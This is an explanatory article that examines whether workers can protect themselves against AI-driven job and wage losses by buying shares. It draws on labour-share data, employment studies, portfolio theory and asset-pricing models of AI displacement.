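# Can individuals hedge against AI labour displacement by investing in financial markets?

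## The advice to own shares in case AI takes your job

Some personal-finance advice tells workers who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to reduce their wages to buy shares in companies, in the hope of gaining as owners what they lose as employees. These workers fear AI labour displacement, the loss of jobs, hours or pay because AI does work that employers used to pay people to do. Proponents call the shares a hedge, meaning a holding that gains value when its owner loses something else, in this case wages. The advice spread in 2025 and 2026 through investment newsletters, personal-finance blogs and business commentary, alongside a related argument about money and power among people who study advanced AI.

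### Shares, funds and trading

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. Its owner may receive part of the company's profit in cash, as a dividend, and may later sell the share for more than it cost. Companies also use profits to buy back their own shares, which leaves fewer shares, each with a claim to a larger part of future profits. Buyers pay for the profits they expect, so a share's price can jump years before those profits arrive. It can also fall while profits are growing, if they grow by less than buyers had expected.

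Most people can buy shares only in listed companies, whose shares trade on a public stock exchange. Any one company may fail, so savers often spread their money over many. They can do this through an index fund, which pools savers' money and buys shares in the companies on a published list, usually in proportion to their market value. Its investors earn close to the average return of those companies, minus a small fee. Holding such a fund for years is the standard form of long-term investing. Trading means buying and selling frequently in the hope of beating other participants. Long-term investors can all gain when profits grow, but a trader who beats the market does so at the expense of someone who trails it.

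### What the proponents say

Lango states the advice most bluntly in *America Is Sleepwalking Into an AI Labor Collapse*, published by the financial publisher InvestorPlace in January 2026. When a company uses AI to double its output without hiring, Lango argues, the extra value goes to profits, and from there to dividends, buybacks and a higher share price. None of it goes to the remaining workers. An earlier version, InvestorPlace's *The Labor Market Is Not Ready*, argues that 6,000 job cuts at the computer maker HP are a tragedy for the households affected but a boon for HP's shareholders. Lango therefore advises workers to own shares in the companies that stand to gain, namely chip designers, operators of very large data centres and developers of AI models. Lango claims that "in either scenario, capital wins", because these companies will earn enormous sums if the AI boom continues, and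 if it turns out to be a bubble, AI will become cheaper and displacement will speed up.

The part of that claim about a bubble is weak, because a burst bubble is a fall in share prices, and the companies Lango recommends would be left selling AI cheaply. Lango also concedes, half in jest, that living off dividends would take about $3 million, and so advises readers to learn to direct AI systems as well as buy shares. The essay ends with a sales pitch for small companies whose shares could supposedly rise tenfold. Ten months later, Fry (2026) wrote for the same publisher, in *The Unlikely Stock That Could “Cushion” an AI Selloff*, that AI shares had peaked in July and that the slide since had been "a disaster for latecomers".

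*Why your portfolio will be your paycheck in the age of AI*, published on the World Economic Forum's website in October 2025, gives a more careful version of this advice. Lodolini and Rouhana, who wrote it, are executives of Alpheya, a company that sells wealth-management technology. They point to the record $1.66 trillion that companies paid in dividends in 2023 and to the chip designer Nvidia, whose market value rose tenfold in two years. They advise people to save first, automate the contributions, spread the money over shares, bonds and property, and keep to the plan when markets fall. They admit that two-thirds of the world's adults lack basic financial literacy, and that nobody knows whether capital markets will stay as open and rewarding as they have been, since companies now stay private for longer. They think these problems strengthen the case for starting early. It is hard to see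 why doubt about future markets does, because a less open and less rewarding market is a reason to expect less from the plan.

Personal-finance bloggers disagree about what to buy. Of Dollars and Data's *How to Invest for a Post-AGI World* offers a choice between owning "the damn robots", hedging one's labour and staying the course. My Money Blog favours a fund that holds the entire US stock market, on the grounds that its investors already own the technology companies and people who buy more of them may miss the cheaper companies that learn to use AI. In Financial Samurai's *The main way to save your children from AI*, a parent describes a plan to secretly set aside $250,000 of AI investments for a son by the time he is 23. The parent assumes returns of only 2% to 8% a year, when government bonds paid 4% to 5%, and says the purpose is partly psychological, because people save harder when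 they own the thing they fear.

The best-known essay behind the advice is L Rudolf L's *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024). AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do nearly all the work people do. The essay argues that money is bad at buying talent, because talented people are rare and hard to recognise, and many of them will not work on just anything for pay. It argues that AI removes these obstacles, because anyone with enough computing power can run copies of the best system. People who hold capital when that happens can turn it directly into results, while everyone else loses the bargaining power their labour gave them. The essay's conclusion is about a society frozen in its existing hierarchy, not about buying shares. Its only comment on personal finance is that the stakes over the next two to ten years go up.

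Readers took *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* as investment advice, but L Rudolf L replied in the comments that whether anyone should save for AGI was not the point. One critic called saving to spend after AGI a bad strategy because abundance would satisfy most private wants cheaply, and the gap between owning a planet and owning half of one matters less than the gap between a good house and a cheap flat today. Another commenter doubted that property rights would survive in their present form. A reply to such doubts was that people should plan for the futures in which their choices make a difference. On that reasoning, the advice to own shares is for a middle range of outcomes, in which AI pushes wages down but goods still cost money and courts still enforce ownership.

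### How automation moves income from workers to owners

Broadly, every sale pays for labour and capital. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* defines capital as everything productive besides labour, such as a barber's chair and scissors. The labour share is the part of income that goes to workers as pay and benefits, and most of the rest goes to the owners of capital.

A hypothetical company sells services for $10 million a year. It pays its staff $6 million and its suppliers and landlord $3 million, and its owners keep $1 million. The company then buys, for $0.5 million, an AI service that does work for which it had been paying $2 million in wages. The wage bill falls to $4 million and the owners' profit rises to $2.5 million, which is the transfer Lango describes. But if rival companies buy the same service and compete by cutting prices, the $1.5 million saving passes to customers and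 the owners' profit returns to $1 million. If the AI supplier has few rivals, it can raise its price and keep much of the saving. The staff lose $2 million in each case, but whether shareholders gain, and which ones, depends on competition.

The US labour share was a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) traces this series, which covers businesses outside farming, back to 1947 and puts its peak at 66.2% in late 1960. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports a broader Commerce Department measure, pay and benefits as a share of the whole economy's income. Its fall to 49.6% leaves 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929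 in which workers received less than half. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) contrasts workers' low share with corporate profits, which rose 9% in the second quarter alone.

AI cannot have caused most of this decline. In a speech covered in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr said the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. It was 63.9% in early 2000 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, so most of the drop came years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Wages can also rise while the share falls, if total income grows faster than pay.

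Economists disagree about how far AI could push down labour's share of income. Albrecht's *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* describes two ways the share could collapse. Machines could become such good substitutes that human work loses its value, or capital could pile up so fast that its income dwarfs the wages people still earn. Albrecht considers the assumption behind the capital route extreme. However much capital already existed, the return on it would have to stay above wear and tear plus whatever savers demand for waiting. Any lasting scarcity, such as a scarcity of land, could break that condition.

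### What AI has done to employment so far

Studies from 2025 and 2026 find little effect on total employment but larger effects on particular groups. Kellogg Insight's *The AI Tidal Wave Doesn’t Have to Drown Workers* (2025) describes the broadest of the earlier studies, by Menaka Hampole and colleagues. They collected 58 million LinkedIn profiles from 2014 to 2023, used them to infer what companies used AI for, and matched those uses to the tasks in each occupation. Demand fell for jobs with many tasks that AI could do. But workers in varied jobs moved to their other tasks, and companies that used AI heavily grew and hired, so the net effect was close to zero. Business and financial occupations still lost 1.9% of their employment share over five years, and architecture and engineering lost 2.6%. The data end in 2023, before most companies had adopted the kind of AI that now worries people.

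Newer data give a similar overall result. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a Yale Budget Lab analysis published in October 2026 found no clear link between AI use and employment. US unemployment was 4.1% that month.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, used records from the payroll company ADP up to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen about 11% since November 2022, while it had grown about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones, up from 15% a year earlier. This was mainly because employers hired fewer young people. The researchers do not claim that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education,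 some of it predates widespread AI use, and national surveys show a smaller one. In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, likewise found in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, though companies that used AI intensively had not shrunk relative to others.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that unemployment among recent US graduates was not significantly higher in summer 2026 than in earlier summers, even after they added people who wanted a job but were not searching. This may be compatible with the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure, because a graduate who fails to become a programmer and works in a shop instead widens that gap but is not unemployed.

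Older workers show a smaller change. In *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?*, a Boston College brief, Sanzenbacher (2026) used a government household survey to check whether employed people aged 55 and over had stopped working a year later. Before ChatGPT, those in occupations exposed to AI were less likely to have stopped. Since then that difference has almost disappeared, and the additional people leaving work have tended to become unemployed rather than retire. The predicted chance of leaving work within a year rises from 8.7% to 11.1% for computer programmers, but only from 13.5% to 13.7% for painters. Sanzenbacher warns that cuts in government research spending may have inflated the estimate, and that a boom in AI start-ups may have hidden part of the effect.

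Displacement can also mean lower pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), written for the asset manager Apollo, measured exposure by how people use the AI system Claude. It found real wage growth 6.7% lower in highly exposed occupations after 2023, with the worst losses among the lowest earners and no detectable effect on employment. This is nearly the reverse of the ADP pattern, in which employment adjusted but base pay did not. Until researchers reconcile these findings, workers cannot be sure whether a hedge should cover job loss or lower pay.

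Company announcements are the newest and least reliable evidence. US employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, 71% more than in October, according to *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), a monthly count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Employers blamed AI for 28% of the November cuts, although total cuts for the year were down 41% (*November layoffs highest in years, report says*, Inland News Today, 2026). Cuts blamed on AI from January to November reached 142,393, up 160% on a year earlier (*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, CFi.CN, 2026). Employers supply these reasons themselves, and may cite AI because it makes them look better. Workers report less job loss from AI. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 US workers in summer 2026, about 9% credited AI with a promotion and about 3% said they had lost a job to it since 2023, though the question about lost jobs misses people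 who were never hired (*AI and the Jobs Never Posted*, SmarterArticles, 2026).

### The argument in four premises

The advice can be written as an argument. A worker who buys shares will recover in investment gains what AI takes away in wages, provided that:

1. shares rise when AI displaces work;
2. the public can buy the shares that rise;
3. individuals earn at least the market's return on what they buy;
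4. workers can afford a large enough holding before they lose income.

A shortfall in any of them reduces the protection, and the effects of several shortfalls multiply. For example, someone who invests half the amount needed, in shares that gain half as much as expected, recovers a quarter of the loss.

Lango argues at length only for the claim that shares rise when work disappears. This requires more than the familiar claim that shares rise over the decades, because the gains have to come when the worker loses wages, and to the companies whose shares the worker owns. The autumn of 2026 is a small warning that the timing can fail. Layoffs that employers blamed on AI jumped sixteenfold in November, but AI shares had been falling since July.

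An AI boom can also enrich the owners of companies whose shares the public cannot buy. In January 2026, when Lango told readers to own the developers of AI models, two of the largest, OpenAI and Anthropic, were not listed on any stock exchange. The market's return is easier to obtain, because an index fund delivers it almost automatically, less its fee. But the newsletters that spread the advice mostly sell selections of individual shares, and their readers need to do at least as well as the fund.

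The advice is weakest for people who have little money to invest. The television investor Kevin O'Leary tells young workers to put 15% of every paycheck into the stock market. *Kevin O’Leary told Gen Z to invest 15% of each paycheck* (Witman, 2026) recounts a debate in which a software engineer asked why workers should have to build wealth from whatever is left of their pay while investors collect the profits. In the employment data, the people AI seems to have hurt first are those who were not hired, and they have no paycheck to invest. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) starts from the problem that if AI takes many jobs, people who had saved little beforehand could not support themselves, and then compares ways of redistributing the gains.

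The next sections test the four premises, starting with how a financial asset can insure a wage. They then cover public alternatives that would give people a share of capital whether or not they had saved for one.

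## How a financial asset can insure a wage

A holding hedges a wage if it returns more when the wage falls than when it doesn't. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 a year and thinks there is a one-in-four chance that AI will cut this to $30,000. A holding that gains $6,000 if the cut comes and loses $2,000 otherwise makes nothing on average, but it is a hedge because it narrows the gap between the good and bad outcomes from $20,000 to $12,000. A holding that gains $5,000 either way makes more on average but is not a hedge, because the gap stays at $20,000. A holding that loses $2,000 if the cut comes and gains $6,000 otherwise makes $4,000 on average but widens the gap to $28,000. The advice to buy shares tends to confuse good returns with protection.

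Saving, diversification and insurance are easily mistaken for hedging. Savings are the same size whether or not the saver loses their job. Diversification protects against the failure of any one company, but a fund of 500 companies can fall in the same recession in which its owner loses a job. An insurance contract pays because the loss happened. State unemployment insurance does this for a lost job, usually for a few months and for part of the pay, but hardly anyone can buy cover for a career that slowly loses its value. Shares, unlike insurance, don't pay out because their owner lost income, so any gain may come in the wrong year or be far too small.

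A lucky bet is hard to tell from a hedge after the fact. Someone who bought AI shares in 2023 and lost their job in 2026 has money to live on. The shares were a hedge if progress in AI both raised their price and ended the job, but a lucky bet if the job ended because the employer's warehouse burned down. The buyer has the same amount of money in both cases, so they have to judge beforehand whether the shares would be worth more if AI takes the work than if it does not.

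In a model published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, Fuster compared an asset whose return rises when its owner's income falls with a loan whose interest rate falls when the borrower's income falls. Consumers in the model generally preferred the loan, although both gave them the same scope to even out good and bad outcomes, probably because buyers of the asset have to pay up front. Under some assumptions, access to such products was worth more than 1% of consumption, but they offset only a fairly small part of the welfare loss from wage risk. Ordinary shares should do worse because they aren't designed to track wages.

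### Future wages as an asset

Economists treat a person's future wages as an asset called human capital, valued at what the expected earnings are worth today. Someone who expects to earn $40,000 a year for 20 years has human capital of about $500,000, if each year of delay reduces a payment's value by 5%. The owner cannot sell this asset and can hardly borrow against it. For young people, it is far larger than all their other assets. *Portfolio Choice over the Life-Cycle* (Benzoni, Collin-Dufresne and Goldstein, 2007) models a 20-year-old graduate with $5,000 in cash, a salary of $15,000 and human capital of about $178,000, all in 1992 dollars.

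Whether savings can protect human capital depends on how the values of the two move together, as Fugazza, Giofré and Nicodano point out for retirement savings in *Can Pension Funds Hedge Wage Risk?* The usual measure is the human-capital beta, which is the percentage change in the value of human capital that goes with a 1% rise in the stock market. At a beta of 0.3, a 10% rise in the market goes with a 3% rise in the value of human capital, and at −0.3 it goes with a 3% fall. Shares are a hedge only if the beta is below zero.

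Yeung, in *Asymmetric Labor Income Risk*, gives the standard rule for the share of savings to hold in stocks, which comes from the economists John Campbell and Luis Viceira:

share in stocks = a + (a − b) × H/W

Here H is human capital, W is financial wealth, b is the human-capital beta, and a is the fraction of total wealth that the person wants exposed to the stock market. This fraction equals the equity premium (the extra yearly return that investors expect from shares over safe government bonds) divided by the product of risk aversion and variance. Risk aversion measures how strongly someone dislikes risk. Variance is the square of volatility, which measures how far yearly returns typically stray from their average.

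The rule assumes that the worker wants a fraction a of total wealth, W + H, exposed to the market. Human capital already supplies b × H of that exposure, so shares have to supply the rest. Dividing that remainder by W gives the proportion of savings to hold in shares.

With a premium of 5%, volatility of 18% and risk aversion of 4, a is about 0.39. If the worker with $500,000 of human capital has saved $250,000, H/W is 2, and the rule gives these holdings:

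| Human-capital beta | Share of savings in stocks | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 56% | $139,000 |
| 0 | 116% | $289,000 |
| −0.3 | 176% | $439,000 |

At a beta of zero, none of the $289,000 in shares is a hedge. The holding is large because a wage that does not move with the market resembles a large holding of safe bonds, so the worker can take more risk with savings. At −0.3, the worker holds an extra $150,000 of shares as a hedge. If the market rises 10%, human capital loses $15,000 and the extra shares gain $15,000. At 0.3, shares and human capital fall together, and the worker owns $139,000 of shares only because they earn a premium for the risk. A smaller premium would shrink all three holdings but would not change the hedge. At a premium of 3%, the allocation to shares at a beta of zero drops from 116% to 69%, but adjacent rows still differ by 60 percentage points.

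Most people cannot hold more than 100% of their savings in shares, because they would have to borrow the difference. Brokers lend against the shares, but they charge more interest than the government pays on its debt, and they sell the shares if the price falls far enough. Lenders rarely accept future wages as security. Benzoni and colleagues therefore limit the people in their main model to holding between 0% and 100% of their savings in shares. Under that limit, the workers with betas of 0 and −0.3 both put everything into shares. The worker with a beta of −0.3, for whom shares are a hedge, holds $250,000 of them instead of $439,000. The worker with a beta of 0 holds the same $250,000 without any hedging reason. In this example, beta changes how much the worker can put into shares only between about 0.08, where the rule gives 100%, and 0.58, where it gives nothing.

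Few savers are near that ceiling. Chang, Hong and Karabarbounis (2017), in *Labor-Market Uncertainty and Portfolio Choice Puzzles*, report that US households that owned risky assets kept about 47% of their financial wealth in them between 1998 and 2007. One reason may be fear for their jobs. In the paper's model, young workers often lose jobs, change occupations and learn only slowly what they can earn, and the average share of savings in risky assets is 56%, compared with 83% without these uncertainties. The model does not rely on any link between wages and share prices, so worry about one's job is by itself a reason to own fewer shares.

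Yeung reaches a similar result by adjusting H for risk, so that a chance of rare, severe losses lowers the value of human capital. In US survey data from 2013 to 2022, households in groups with more severe downside pay risk kept less of their money in directly held shares, and those with more upside kept more. Losing a career to AI is a severe downside risk, so a worker who buys more shares in response needs a beta clearly below zero to justify the purchase.

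### The sign of the beta before AI

Human capital isn't traded, so it has no market price, and researchers have to infer its beta. *The Returns on Human Capital* (Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh, 2006) inferred it from how much Americans spent between 1947 and 2004. Unexpected changes in the value of US companies were typically about 13.5% a year, while unexpected changes in consumption were only 0.8%. If people had owned only financial assets, their spending should have been at least five times as volatile as it was. The paper attributes the difference to human capital, whose returns offset the swings in financial assets. It estimates that these returns have a correlation of −0.68 with share returns, where −1 would mean that the two always moved in opposite directions. Combined with the volatilities the paper reports, that implies a beta of about −0.45, and the worker in the example would want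 205% of savings in stocks.

Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh's finding that returns on human capital and shares move in opposite directions is the strongest pre-AI support for the idea that shares hedge wages, but much of it rests on a quantity that nobody has observed. Human capital can lose value because expected wages fall, or because people demand a higher return on it, which makes the same wages worth less today. The negative relationship depends on that required return, which they calculated as a residual. Good news for share prices tended to come with slightly better news about future wage growth. With a fixed required return, their figures give a beta of about 0.05, close to zero. That beta is more relevant to someone who needs a wage to pay the rent, because it reflects only changes in expected wages.

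They did find one pattern that fits the advice. Good news about future wages tended to be bad news about future payouts to company owners. But the relationship was weak, and in the annual data they could not distinguish it from zero.

Benzoni and colleagues get a positive beta by looking at decades instead of years. In their main model, wages and share prices are uncorrelated in the short run. But total wages and total dividends return to a stable ratio in the long run, so when companies prosper, pay catches up over roughly seven years. A 20-year-old has 45 working years for this to happen. They calculate that about half of such a person's human capital is in effect a holding of shares, and that this person should put no savings into shares, or bet against the market if possible. Older workers have less time for pay to catch up, so they can own more shares, until the holding peaks about seven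 years before retirement. At a beta of 0.5, the worker in the example should keep only 16% of savings in stocks, and someone whose human capital exceeds about 3.4 times savings should keep none.

The statistical evidence for a stable ratio is weak. Data from 1929 to 2004 support it, but data from after the Second World War are inconclusive. If pay takes 20 years to catch up, 60 years of records contain only about three independent observations, as Benzoni and colleagues acknowledge. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Lifecycle Investment Decisions and Labor Income Risk*, their result holds for equity premiums between 4% and 6%. It does not hold when risk aversion is 3 instead of 5, and the 20-year-old then buys plenty of shares. Chang and colleagues cite later work by Mark Huggett and Greg Kaplan that found a weaker link between human capital and shares.

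AI raises a more basic problem for the assumption of a stable ratio. Benzoni and colleagues defend it by arguing that if wages and profits drifted apart permanently, labour's share of income would end up at zero or 100%, which seems implausible. But people who buy shares to hedge against AI fear a drift towards zero. The assumption that makes shares a bad hedge for the young therefore rules out the event these buyers want to hedge against. The US labour share has already been falling for far more than seven years.

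Both estimates also average over every kind of shock. Recessions raise the beta because they cut profits and jobs together, while a transfer of income from workers to owners lowers it. A worker worried about AI needs to know the beta for that kind of transfer alone, and economists have only recently begun to model how share prices would respond to it.

### Whether households hedge

*Hedging Labor Income Risk* (Betermier, Jansson and colleagues, 2011) followed 73,346 Swedish households from 1999 to 2002, including 3,815 in which the main earner changed industry. Following the same households over time matters because a bold person may choose both a risky job and risky shares, which in a snapshot looks like the opposite of hedging. A household that moved from the industry with the steadiest pay, metal recycling, to the one with the most variable pay, fund management, cut the share of its portfolio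 in risky assets by up to 35%, or $15,575. The researchers measured how variable pay was, but not whether it moved with the market. Because people choose when to change jobs, the researchers also compared job moves in 1996–98 with portfolio changes in 1999–2002, and found no sign that the type of household explained the result.

*Countercyclical Income Risk and Portfolio Choices* finds, using Swedish records, that workers whose worst income losses come when share prices do badly are less likely to own shares, and invest less in them if they do. The pattern fades as workers near retirement and their human capital runs down, as the portfolio rule implies. It also holds within pairs of identical twins.

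*Hedging, stock market participation and portfolio choice* (Massa and Simonov, 2003) found that Swedish investors favoured shares that moved with their own income, typically those of companies near home or in their own line of work. Only the wealthy showed some sign of hedging, and investors who hedged earned lower returns than those who bought familiar shares.

The Swedish findings are compatible. Households whose pay becomes riskier own fewer shares, and the shares they still own are familiar ones. Betermier and colleagues note that this preference for familiar shares was much weaker among people who had changed profession, moved or lost a job. If the preference carries over to AI, people who work in AI will be the most inclined to buy AI shares, and translators will buy few of them.

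### A translator, an engineer and a nurse

A translator who buys AI shares has a plausible hedge. Better AI translation lowers the price of the translator's work, and if AI systems improve in general, the companies that sell them may earn more. But translation is a tiny part of what those companies sell, so their shares could fall along with translators' pay, for instance if a price war made AI cheap. The share price already reflects how well machines translate, so a translator who buys now is protected against further progress in AI but not against the pay translators have already lost.

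An AI engineer whose employer pays partly in its own shares has nearly the opposite of a hedge. Gioino (2026), in *AI's entry-level hiring nightmare is another gift to boomers' retirement plans*, describes young employees of AI companies whose salary, bonus, career and shares all depend on the same market story, so they could lose their jobs just as their portfolios fall. Some have made 20 times their money on paper, according to a wealth adviser Gioino interviewed, and those who joined later worry that one company will win the whole market. These gains came from the same boom that paid the employees' salaries, and losing the job can shrink them, because employees who leave usually forfeit shares they have been promised but not yet given.

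The shares might cover one risk the engineer faces. If AI systems become good enough to write the employer's software, the company could prosper while dismissing the people who built it. The shares would hedge against that displacement but add to the engineer's losses in a bust. An engineer more worried about a bust would do better to sell the shares on receipt and buy something unrelated to AI, while one who expects automation at a thriving company has some reason to keep a few.

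For a nurse, an index fund is mostly a long-term investment rather than a hedge. Hospitals need people at the bedside, and if a nurse's pay hardly moves with the stock market, the beta is near zero and the rule favours a large holding of shares for the premium alone. The fund probably has a lot of its money in AI companies. Gioino reports that the ten largest mutual funds in American workplace pension plans hold on average 38% of their money in technology and communications companies. If those shares crash, the nurse loses savings but keeps the job. The fund would hedge the nurse's pay only if displacement spread so widely that office workers retrained as nurses and bid down wages, while profits across the economy rose.

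### One occupation or every worker

The translator's risk is specific to one occupation, while the nurse's remote risk would come from a fall in wages everywhere. Insurance works well when some people lose and others prosper, because those who prosper can compensate the rest. Translators could in principle share their risk with nurses in this way. If wages fell for everyone, no group of workers could pay the claims. Owners of capital would gain, so the natural hedge is a share in what they own.

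A broad index fund is a poor hedge for the wages of a single occupation. Massa and Simonov describe work by Steven Davis and Paul Willen, who found no correlation between US workers' income and share prices overall, but did find that the incomes of several occupations moved with the shares of particular industries or of companies of a particular size. *International diversification and labor income risk* likewise reports that the shares that would best hedge wages differ greatly between industries, and suggests that pension funds covering a single occupation could choose shares to suit it. A translator would need to know in advance which companies' shares would rise as translators' pay fell.

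Most wage risk affects individual workers rather than whole occupations. In Benzoni and colleagues' model, shocks specific to one person account for nine-tenths of the variance in lasting changes to pay, and no traded asset tracks them. Economists call this incomplete markets, meaning that no available asset fully insures the risk. A fund that holds the whole market could protect a worker only against the part of the loss that falls on workers in general. It therefore gives the least protection against losses concentrated in particular groups, like those in the early studies of AI.

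## Whether AI shares rise when AI displaces workers

An older theory of innovation gives a reason to doubt that the shares most people own would rise when AI displaces workers. *Displacement risk and asset returns* (Gârleanu, Panageas and Kogan, 2012) models an economy of overlapping generations in which innovation makes older workers' skills less valuable and cuts existing companies' profits by exposing them to more competition. A worker with savings in existing companies therefore loses wages and wealth together. The natural hedge would be a stake in the companies that do the displacing, but workers can't buy shares in many of them because they don't exist yet.

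Gârleanu and colleagues call this displacement risk. They estimated its size by comparing the consumption of people born in different periods, and found support for the model. If they are right, the market as a whole tends to fall when innovation makes workers' skills obsolete, and part of the high average return on shares compensates investors for that risk. CBS News explains that the innovators among existing companies are typically growth companies, whose share prices rest on expected future profits. Their shares offer a partial hedge, so investors accept lower average returns on them.

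### A model of a sudden displacement

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), by an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, applies this theory to AI. It describes an economy with two groups. A typical household works and buys listed shares. AI owners hold restricted AI equity, meaning founders' stakes, shares of unlisted companies and other claims that the household cannot buy. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI's productivity that takes income from the household.

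The example in the paper has three steps:

1. When the singularity comes, total consumption in the economy rises by 50%, but the household's share of it halves. A household that consumed $50,000 worth of goods a year now consumes $37,500, a fall of 25%, although the economy produces half as much again.
2. AI companies, which paid 15% of all dividends, now pay 32%. Total dividends also rise by 50%, so AI dividends grow to 3.2 times their old level and other dividends to 1.2 times.
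3. Investors decide beforehand what to pay for each kind of share. An extra dollar is worth more to someone who has become poorer. With a risk aversion of 4, a household whose consumption has fallen by a quarter values it 0.75⁻⁴ times as much as before, or about 3.2 times. Dividends paid after a singularity therefore count for far more in the price than their small probability would suggest.

Chen expresses the result as a price-dividend ratio, the price of a share divided by the dividend it pays in a year. Leaving aside the risk of human extinction, the ratio is A / (1 − A), where

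A = 0.905 × [(1 − p) + p × 3.16 × G]

Here p is the yearly chance of a singularity, and G is the growth in dividends if it comes. The 0.905 reflects the household's impatience and ordinary economic growth. For non-AI shares, G is 1.2, so a p of 0.5% gives a ratio of about 11.1. The formula overstates the ratio for AI shares because after one singularity AI companies have less of the economy left to gain. The error is small at a p of 0.1%, but at 1% the formula gives about 76, while the exact ratio is 26.5. The table therefore uses the paper's exact ratios, which are calculated numerically. Its last two columns apply these ratios to a $100,000 purchase.

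| Yearly chance of singularity | AI shares' ratio | Other shares' ratio | AI relative to other | Dividends on $100,000 of AI shares, before | Dividends after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 | $9,600 | $30,800 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 | $6,500 | $20,600 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 | $3,800 | $12,100 |

If the yearly chance of a singularity is 0.5%, investors pay 1.4 times as much for a dollar of AI dividends as for a dollar of other dividends. If the chance is 1%, they pay twice as much. Extinction risk shrinks this gap, because dividends are worthless if humanity dies out. If one singularity in five ended humanity, the ratio at a 1% yearly chance would fall from 2.0 to 1.7.

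Chen's model assumes that shares rise when AI displaces workers, so it is not evidence that they do. In the model, listed dividends rise by half, and even non-AI companies pay 20% more. In the 2012 model, by contrast, existing companies, including listed ones, lose profits to newcomers.

We cannot tell from share prices whether AI shares rise when AI displaces workers. Since 2015, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. This could be because investors pay extra for a hedge, or because technology companies' profits grew faster. The paper acknowledges this, and also that both indices contain AI companies.

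AI agents wrote most of the paper. Chen gave them an outline of about a page and a half and a set of 25 tests, had them produce five drafts, chose the best and corrected a handful of errors by hand. Chen concedes in the preface that Proposition 3 is wrong as stated. It says that households unable to hedge may rationally want to stop AI development even when it would probably benefit them. Chen says that this holds only without extinction risk, that the outline should have left that risk out of this part, and that the agents checking the paper missed the error. The price results do not depend on Proposition 3, and the figures for non-AI shares are easy to check with the formula above.

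### Why the hedge is expensive and partial

Other frightened people want the same shares, which makes the protection expensive. In the table, $100,000 of AI shares pays $30,800 a year after the singularity if investors had put its yearly chance at 0.1%, but only $12,100 after the same singularity if they had put the chance at 1%. A worker who buys after everyone has started worrying gets less than half the protection for the same money, and a lower income from the shares in every year that the singularity doesn't come.

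In the model, AI shares are priced so that the typical household is just willing to hold them. Even at that price, workers who expect to lose much more than a quarter of their consumption have a reason to own more of them than the typical household does. A nurse whose job is safe would be paying for insurance that other people need more than she does.

The hedge is partial because the household cannot buy restricted AI equity, which receives much of the gain. Chen argues that if it could, it could hedge its loss fully and most of the extra price of AI shares would disappear. The 25% fall in consumption already includes the household's returns on listed shares. Chen does not calculate how much worse off the household would be without them, so we don't know how much of a lost wage AI shares would replace. Workers also cannot all solve the problem by buying more shares, because their buying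 raises the price of the shares but not the dividends the companies pay.

### Taxing the gains

In Chen's last extension, the government can tax the AI owners after a singularity and give the money to the household. Part of the money is lost to waste, fraud and administration, and the share lost grows with the tax rate. In the 25% example, the household consumes 70% of total output before the singularity and 35% afterwards. If the government takes 30% of what the AI owners consume and loses 27% of the proceeds, then by the paper's formula the household ends up about 5% better off than before the singularity, instead of 25% worse off.

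Transfers help more when the singularity is much larger. If the economy grows tenfold but the household keeps only a twentieth of its former share, its consumption halves without transfers. With the same tax and the same waste, it would consume 3.5 times as much as before. Without transfers, the household would value protection so highly that the model gives no finite price for AI shares.

The tax works where buying shares doesn't because it applies to the restricted equity. It also makes AI shares cheaper, because people who expect government help have less need to hedge. The most important assumption is that the government can still collect the tax from people who by then control most of the economy and might live abroad.

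### AI betas

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, measured which shares rise when people use more AI. They used records from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use. The records cover 380 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers combined weekly growth in tokens, spending and users into one index, then calculated how strongly each company's share price moved with it, which they call the company's AI beta.

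Shares in the fifth of companies with the highest AI betas later outperformed those in the fifth with the lowest by 0.6 percentage points a week, or more than 30% a year. The gap was 0.35 points after the researchers removed the influence of semiconductor shares on the betas, and 0.34 points after they left out weeks when leading developers released new models. In other developed countries it was only 0.1 points, and in emerging markets, including China, they could not distinguish it from zero.

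These high returns are the opposite of what the hedging theory predicts, because investors should accept lower returns on shares they value as a hedge. Borri and colleagues suggest that investors may see these shares as risky and want extra return for holding them. They also suggest that investors may have kept revising their estimates of which companies AI would help, in which case the high returns came from a run of good news that need not continue. Their data cannot rule this out, since the sample covers 28 months of rapid AI growth and ends three months before AI shares peaked.

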